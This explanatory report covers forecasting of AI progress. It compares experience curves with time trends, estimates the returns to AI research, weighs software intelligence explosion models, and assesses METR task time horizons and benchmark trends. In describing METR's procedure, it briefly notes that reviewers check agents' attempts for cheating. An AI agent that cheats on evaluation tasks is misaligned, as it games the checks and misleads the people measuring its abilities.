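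| Product | Yearly change in log cost (*μ*) | Yearly growth of log cumulative production | Exponent (*ω*) | Exponent × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.58 | −0.85 | −0.49 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.63 | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| Solar modules | −0.12 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| Laser diodes | −0.29 | 0.82 | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Milk | −0.020 | 0.007 | −2.59 | −0.018 |

The first and last columns of numbers nearly match, except for laser diodes, whose production was unusually erratic. The expected errors match too. For Wright's law without autocorrelation, Lafond and colleagues derive

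expected squared error = *σ*² × (*τ* + (future growth of *x*)² / (sum of squared past yearly growths of *x*))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the shocks and *τ* the horizon in years. If *x* grows by the same amount in each of *m* past and *τ* future years, that amount cancels out of the fraction and leaves *τ*²/*m*, which gives the same formula as for the random walk with drift.

Erratic production would help Wright's law, because forecasters could see how costs respond when experience grows faster or slower than usual. But the law measures experience by cumulative production, which one bad year barely changes. For magnesium, yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.63 log units for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate production from before the records began. They assumed it had grown at the same average rate as recorded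 production, which made experience look smoother still.

An experience curve can have a large exponent even when experience did little to lower costs. Milk's exponent of −2.59 implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts its cost by 83 percent, but at the recorded rate of growth, a doubling takes about a century. Dairy farming probably improved for other reasons while production rose slowly, and dividing the rate of cost decline by the rate of production growth gave a large exponent.

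Other studies disagree about which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Alberth that found experience curves much better than time trends. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and co-authors, who measured experience by patents and found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. This supports the time trend, though patents are a poor measure of what engineers have learned.

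### What counts as experience for an algorithm

Workers who build aircraft or solar panels get better at it with practice, and cumulative production is a reasonable measure of their practice. Algorithms have no comparable production, because once someone has written an efficient training program, others can copy it at almost no cost, and making more copies doesn't improve it.

Widespread use of a model can still lead to improvements, because engineers who serve millions of customers have a strong reason to make the model cheaper to run, and the revenue pays for research. An experience curve that plots cost per answer against the number of answers served would be close to Wright's original idea. But this kind of learning mostly lowers the cost of running models rather than the compute needed to train them.

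Research effort is a more natural choice. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for effort, so counting researchers, papers or research spending would measure the supposed cause more directly. Training compute is another candidate, because researchers learn from the models they train. It also affects measured efficiency more directly, since some methods save more compute in larger runs.

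For each candidate, a researcher has to decide whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that someone studying chess programs could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base.

### From a model of research to an experience curve

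Economists have a standard model of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain national productivity. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software and *I* is the research input per year, such as the number of researchers. The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. *β* determines how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises, and *λ* determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If *λ* is below 1, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace.

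The model implies an experience curve:

1. Multiply both sides by *A*^*β*. The left side becomes the yearly change in *A*^*β* divided by *β*, so *A*^*β* rises by *βθI*^*λ* each year.
2. Add up the years. *A*^*β* equals its starting value plus *βθQ*, where *Q* is the accumulated total of *I*^*λ*.
3. Once *Q* is large enough for the starting value not to matter, *A* is proportional to *Q*^(1/*β*).
4. The compute needed for a fixed result is proportional to 1/*A*, so its logarithm is a constant minus (1/*β*) × log *Q*.

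This is Wright's law with accumulated research in place of accumulated production. If the yearly input grows at a constant logarithmic rate, *Q* grows at *λ* times that rate and efficiency at *λ*/*β* times it. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, *r*:

*r* = *λ*/*β* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

At *r* = 1, doubling the cumulative research input doubles efficiency. At *r* = 2 it quadruples efficiency, and at *r* = 0.5 it raises efficiency by 41 percent. In Wright's terms, *r* is the experience exponent with its sign reversed. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives a valid estimate of *r* only if both rates have been constant for long enough. Under that same condition, Wright's law and the general Moore's law are indistinguishable.

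### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish how many tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as the research input. To measure efficiency, they converted 255 measurements of playing strength into savings in compute, treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

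Between 2013 and 2024, the input grew by 23 percent a year and efficiency by 55 percent, so dividing the second rate by the first gives returns of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole model, they got *β* = 0.476 and *λ* = 0.392, for returns of only 0.825. If testing kept growing at the same rate, efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 19 percent a year with returns of 0.825, but could continue at 55 percent with returns of 2.4.

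Erdil and colleagues also ran something close to a hindcast. They fitted the full model and a version in which research input had no effect to the first 80 percent of the data, then scored both on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the full model as under the other version. But they chose the 80 percent cut-off so that the fitting period would include a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to evaluate positions, and a forecaster working before 2020 would not have had that data.

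In four other fields, they had only one average rate of efficiency growth each, and they counted authors of relevant papers as the research input. They combined this with assumptions about plausible values of *β* and *λ*:

| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
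| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

(The range for chess covers 95 percent and the others 90 percent. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and efficiency here means how few trials it needs.)

The estimate for SAT solvers is weaker than it looks because nobody directly measured the two-year doubling time it uses for solver efficiency. Erdil and colleagues inferred that figure from another paper's finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, together with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

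*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, summarises these results as returns of about 1.25 for software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, extends the results to language models. Its central estimates, which use published papers as the research input, are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

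Ho and Whitfill then measured input as a mix of staff and compute at OpenAI. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending had grown by about 1.3 log units a year and its staff by 0.85. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of its research spending, so the combined input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Efficiency grew by 1.1, so the returns are 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96, about half the estimate based on papers.

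### The October 2026 estimate

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, combined several of these measurements in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log units a year and research staff at leading AI companies by 0.86. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

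The 0.92 is a weighted average of four quite different estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test, which is 1.17 log units a year after removing hardware gains. The rest is split equally among training compute for language models (0.99), training compute for image recognition (0.92) and the part of the gain in language models that does not depend on scale (0.09). Using only the highest estimate would give returns of 1.36, and using only the lowest would give 0.10.

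The choice of input matters at least as much. If the input includes experiment compute as well as staff, it grows by 1.15 log units a year and the returns fall to 0.80. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year. That growth rate would imply returns of more than 4.

The periods do not match either. The staff figures begin in late 2022, but the language-model estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and the image-recognition estimate covers 2012 to 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, the efficiency gains came from a smaller increase in effort, and the true returns were higher.

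### A slowdown in compute

Suppose the compute used for training has been growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. (Tadepalli uses a similar figure, 4.5-fold, for the largest training runs.) If efficiency depends on compute, the exponent is

ln 3 / ln 4.1 = 1.10/1.41 = 0.78

so ten times the compute would go with about six times the efficiency. While compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, this curve gives a 243-fold gain over five years, exactly as the time trend does.

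If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, from 1.41 to 0.71 a year, compute grows 2.02-fold a year and becomes 34 times as large in five years. On the experience curve, efficiency then rises by a factor of 34^0.78, or about 16. The time trend still gives a 243-fold rise because it does not depend on compute. The two forecasts differ by 2.7 log units, nearly as much as the standard deviation of 3.0 in the five-year forecast that uses a borrowed volatility.

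The 16-fold figure assumes that efficiency follows each year's compute. If it follows cumulative compute, as Wright's law would have it, the slowdown takes longer to have its full effect, because the running total is still catching up with the rapid growth of earlier years:

| Compute over the next five years | Time trend | Efficiency follows yearly compute | Efficiency follows cumulative compute |
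|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.1-fold a year | 243-fold | 243-fold | 243-fold |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 243-fold | 35-fold | 42-fold |
| Grows 2.02-fold a year | 243-fold | 16-fold | 21-fold |
| Stays at its present yearly level | 243-fold | no gain | 3.4-fold |

In the bottom row, where compute stops growing, a curve based on yearly compute alone predicts no progress. Few people would expect that, which is a reason to doubt the curve. The time trend is just as hard to believe, since it implies that a freeze in compute would not affect progress.

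### The growth of global AI compute

Growth in the world's supply of AI compute has already slowed. In October 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The natural log of the annual growth factor fell by about half, from 1.79 to 0.92, much like the slowdown in the example.

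Growth may have slowed further within that period, but Epoch AI did not find the change statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total capacity in use has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the year to November 2026, it grew 2.6-fold.

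This slowdown could in principle test the experience curve. If efficiency followed global compute, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency should have fallen by roughly half since 2023, whereas a time trend implies no change. But current estimates of efficiency growth are far too uncertain to show whether this happened, since a fall from 1.8 to 0.9 log units a year would fit inside Ho's 80 percent interval.

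It is also unclear whether compute growth has slowed at the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar also buys 49 percent more computing each year, their compute is growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year. These growth rates are rough because the 49 percent covers chip purchases up to 2025, and the companies rent much of their capacity. A forecaster sees a sharp slowdown using global compute but may see none using Anthropic's.

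Also, most of this compute goes to uses other than training. Ho observes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against progress depending strictly on the size of training runs, though post-training and experiments may have used more compute in the same period.

### Inputs that rise together

Staff, compute and efficiency in AI have all risen quickly. With efficiency growing by 1.10 log units a year, we can describe this growth as an exponent of 1.28 on leading companies' staff, an exponent of 0.78 on training compute, or a trend of 1.10 per calendar year. All three fit equally well if growth rates are constant. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of one input changes and the others do not.

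More data of the same kind would help little. Erdil and colleagues show that when the logarithms of input and output have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of observations for estimating *β* and *λ* separately is the actual number multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². For American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, the correlation was 0.974, so 67 years of data amounted to about three effective observations. They could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. The ratio *λ*/*β* is easier to estimate, but only if one assumes that the chosen input affects output.

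Chess allowed a better test because the number of Stockfish tests rose and fell instead of following a smooth curve. The usual records of AI research lack this variation. A company could provide it by sharply cutting its research compute while keeping its staff, and carefully measuring its efficiency before and after.

### Reverse causation

Causation could also run from cost to production, because people usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues deliberately left this effect out to keep their model simple. In AI, better algorithms make models more useful, which attracts investors, who pay for more researchers and chips.

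Suppose efficiency rises threefold a year for reasons unrelated to the size of training budgets, and companies respond to each log unit of efficiency by raising compute 1.28 log units. Compute would then grow 4.1-fold a year and the apparent exponent would be 0.78, as in the example above. If an electricity shortage then slowed compute growth, efficiency would still rise threefold a year, and the 16-fold forecast would be far too low.

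Erdil and colleagues accept that this problem could overturn their result for chess, because volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising. The usual remedy is to find something that affects efficiency only by changing the research input, but they looked and found nothing convincing. They note that the bias could go in either direction, depending on how people choose what to work on.

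An experiment would avoid the problem. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve an algorithm. The results would show whether compute causes progress at small scale. To find out whether it also does so at the scale of the largest training runs, someone would have to pay for experiments of that size.

### Experiment compute and outside research

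A curve based on staff alone credits people with progress that may have needed more chips. That makes little difference as long as both keep growing in proportion, but it matters if companies add researchers without adding compute. Ho and Whitfill use a standard economic formula for combining the two:

research input = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If compute stays fixed and labour doubles, the input rises by only 26 percent, so the returns to adding labour alone are a third of the full returns. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and all their central estimates are then below 1. Josephson found that the improvements most useful at scale need the most compute to discover, which also suggests that adding labour without compute has limited returns.

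Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run about twice as many experiments at a given level of performance, so experimentation can grow even when hardware does not. This works for experiments that researchers can keep small, but not for ideas they must test at the scale of the latest models, because those experiments grow along with the models.

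Estimates of how easily labour can replace compute depend on the same distinction. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when it cannot. The elasticity is 2.58 when the input is all research compute, but about zero when the input is frontier-scale experiments. Between these cases, there is probably some limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, under one commonly used assumption, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold with today's compute.

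Company figures also leave out outside research. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip a layer of the network and drew heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would lower the growth rate of the input and raise the estimated returns, so leaving it out partly offsets the error from omitting experiment compute.

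### Research done by AI

All these estimates treat research input as something people choose and efficiency as the result, which becomes less accurate as AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. Spending is a crude measure of useful work, and no company can sustain that rate, which is about 4,000-fold per year, but headcount clearly no longer captures the whole input. Tadepalli's estimate assumes that AI did only a small share of the research during the period it covers.

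If AI adds to research input faster than companies hire, the past input grew faster than the staff figures show, and the true returns are lower than 1.07. But the future input would also grow faster, because more efficient algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to efficiency. Replacing *I* with *A* in the research model gives

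growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, returns exceed 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, a pattern researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If returns are below 1, growth slows down.

Small differences in the returns lead to very different forecasts. In this model, each doubling of accumulated research, net of duplication, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*r* − 1). With returns of 1.07, growth becomes 5 percent faster per doubling. It becomes 32 percent slower at the low end of Tadepalli's interval and 2.9 times as fast at the high end. In Tadepalli's fuller model, which also requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulations. Knowing the current growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing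 all the other inputs together.

The model is also doubtful at such speeds. Ho and Whitfill point out that it was designed for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and that it does not limit how much research can happen at once. With enough AI researchers, it implies almost instant progress, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Past data on human research therefore cannot show how well the curve would hold once AI does most of the research.

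## Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmark and task-length trends

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI systems can do without knowing whether staff, chips or ideas drive AI progress. Two especially influential trends are Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores, and METR's measure of the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Both have risen fairly smoothly, although the inputs behind them have grown much less evenly.

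### Why capability can look smoother than its causes

Capability depends on spending, hardware, data and algorithms together, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Ho and colleagues fit this relationship to Meta's Llama models and found that doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so a developer that gets only half the chips it expected loses about two and a half months of progress.

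A trend through the best models also hides setbacks at individual companies, because it follows whichever company is ahead. In late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress. If the leading company had stalled, a rival would probably have overtaken it within months.

This averaging only helps with problems that affect one company or one input at a time. Investors pay for chips, staff and data, so a fall in investment would slow all three at once. A smooth record from years of rising investment doesn't show how large that effect would be.

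One measure can change abruptly while overall capability changes much less. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR estimates that overall capability at Anthropic has been rising only about twice as fast as before. The two companies may differ, but nothing suggests a sevenfold acceleration in capability at either.

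### Saturated tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they flatten out near the top. For WinoGrande, a common-sense test, Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve implies 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5, which came out about two and a half years later. A straight line through those two scores would pass 100 percent within another two years. By then the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

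Very hard tests have the opposite problem. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores give little evidence of how much better a model would have to be to pass. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests.

Ho and colleagues put different tests on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, with continuously updated data and a rescaled range.

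A single capability score leaves out differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images. The score also depends on which tests are included, because a benchmark that its makers split into two would count twice.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's unit is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

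1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
3. An AI agent with suitable tools makes six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers check for cheating and correct the scores.
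4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. Suppose *a* is 7 and *b* is 1. The left side is zero when *p* is 50 percent, so the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent would have a 75 percent chance on a one-hour task and 13 percent on an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon would be only 49 minutes.

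A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chances of success also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than an experienced employee.

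METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. For models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

### Doubling times since March 2025

METR first published the trend in March 2025, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are mostly faster:

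| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
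| November 2026 | Recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The August 2025 figure comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the four January figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). For that revision, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. Older models mostly got shorter horizons and newer ones longer, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed. For example, one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

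Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this effect on seven models that METR had tested with both sets of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose 1.206 times as fast on the new tasks as on the old ones (95 percent interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. The change of tasks thus accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two versions. The 1.206 figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a distortion of 10 percent would take about 31 models.

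The better evidence for a speed-up comes from comparing periods within one set of tasks. On both the old and the new tasks, horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than since 2023. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their capability scores, which rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. But when they tried the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. The two results also cover many of the same models.

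METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 110 days (3.6 months). That doubling time is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. METR changed its tasks again between the two most recent measurements, so the difference between them does not show that progress slowed.

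### Scoring the seven-month trend

METR's original forecast is easy to check against later models. When METR first published the trend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 56 minutes on the old tasks. Doubling that horizon every seven months gives the forecasts for later models. Ho and colleagues note that METR's original paper also identified a possible shift to four-month doublings in 2024, so a forecaster could also have chosen the faster rate.

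| Model | Months later | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 2.9 hours | 6.8 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 7.5 hours | 36 hours | about 40 hours |

(METR made the first two estimates with the old tasks and the others with newer ones. The last row takes a work week as 40 hours and counts months to METR's November report, which slightly flatters both forecasts.)

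After 21 months, the forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of about five (1.7 log units). It had predicted an eightfold rise (2.1 log units), so on a log scale the error was about 80 percent as large as the predicted change. The forecast that assumed a four-month doubling time stayed within a factor of two throughout, but in March 2025 it was based on little more than a year of models, while the seven-month forecast was based on six years. Growth stayed close to exponential, and most of the error came from the choice of rate.

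Measurement error makes this score less precise than it looks in the table. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks ran from under two hours to 21 hours, which includes both forecasts. For Opus 4.6 it was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes only the faster one.

Restarting the extrapolation from a newer model improves the forecast, but the result can still be much too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the task-length record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. In November, with a month of the year left, METR's estimate was a work week, about twice what the trend implied.

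### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues made their own forecast in October 2025. They fitted a straight line to the capability of models that were the best available when released, and found a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line by three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They then converted capability into task length with a formula fitted to METR's data:

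time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours. If capability starts at GPT-5's level and grows by 0.45 or 0.67 units a year for three years, the formula gives 440 or 5,020 hours. Those match the interval's bounds of 2.6 and 30 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. METR counts human working time, so in 40-hour weeks the interval is about 11 to 126 weeks and the central forecast is 71 weeks, well over a year of work. The central forecast is also higher than the formula supports. The formula gives 8 calendar weeks for growth of 0.55 units a year and 11 for a capability of 4.4.

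The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes a constant rate and covers only the error in estimating that rate. Ho and colleagues found rates of 0.352 before April 2024 and 0.689 after, both outside the interval. Starting from GPT-5, the slower rate would give a horizon of less than one calendar week in October 2028, and the faster rate would give 37 calendar weeks.

So far, progress has been near the top of the forecast range. For November 2026, the formula gives about 28 hours at the central rate and 18 to 44 hours across the interval. A 40-hour work week falls within that range. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, they will reach about 20 calendar weeks in October 2028, close to the published 17. This agreement calls for some caution because the formula was fitted to METR's older measurements and the work-week figure comes from different tasks.

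### Time, compute and other predictors

All these forecasts use the calendar date as their only predictor. Ho and colleagues tested this approach with a hindcast, extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, and every later model that set a record was a reasoning model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single forecast made from one date.

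No published study seems to have compared time and compute as predictors on the same models, and there is barely enough public data to do so. Of the 62 AI systems Costa examined, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models often keep their compute secret, and none of the open-weight models in the sample had a time horizon. Costa also warns against treating the missing figures as random, since secrecy varies by company and has increased over time.

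The limited evidence does not favour training compute alone as a predictor of capabilities. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 0.56 units higher, about a year's normal progress. Chip supply was no better a guide to the 2024 acceleration in capabilities. Epoch AI found that growth in new computing capacity slowed from its 2023 surge to about 2.5-fold a year, while the pace of capability progress roughly doubled. A forecaster who tied capabilities to chip sales would have expected a slowdown. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers train models on chips bought earlier and have recently put more compute into post-training.

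One measure of capability can predict another quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to about 60 percent of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. But they chose the test models at random, not from a later period, so the result helps estimate the horizon of an existing model but provides little evidence about the horizons of next year's models.

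Another approach uses transcripts of models' work on tests they have already mastered. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had an AI judge compare correct answers from older and newer models, then used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, this cut the squared error to about a fifth of what it would be if one assumed no improvement. When tested retrospectively on earlier periods, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Like time trends, it seems to be less accurate for new kinds of model.

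Accumulated research effort is the closest equivalent to experience in Wright's law, but nobody appears to have tested how well it predicts the index or time horizons. The only comparable evidence is the earlier test on the chess program Stockfish.

### Long tasks and uncertain human times

Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. The longest tasks in METR's 228-task set take people about 30 hours, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The November measurements include longer tasks, but according to Faisal, their human completion times are mostly estimates too.

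Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about tasks that few people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, that could still distort the trend, because the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks.

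Doublings of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of improvement. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimate this relationship from the data. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used.

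Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. When they estimated each model's underlying ability and rescaled it, the result almost exactly matched METR's published trend. Their findings matter more for forecasts beyond the current tasks, because a forecaster could predict ability correctly and still be badly wrong about task length in 2028. Horizons will jump quickly from one week to one month if month-long tasks are only slightly harder than week-long ones, but will appear to stall if difficulty rises steeply over that range.

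The evidence also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's data. Mistakes in its choice of tasks would affect all 52 results, so these results are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well models do on work their employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared those figures with time horizons calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80 percent success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes.

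METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a gap of this size alone is not evidence against the growth rate. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the slower growth persists, extrapolated time horizons will increasingly overstate what AI can do in practice.

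Work that requires judgement is even harder to forecast. For its November report, METR asked models to design evaluations its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly inadequate. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a rate of improvement and extrapolate from it.

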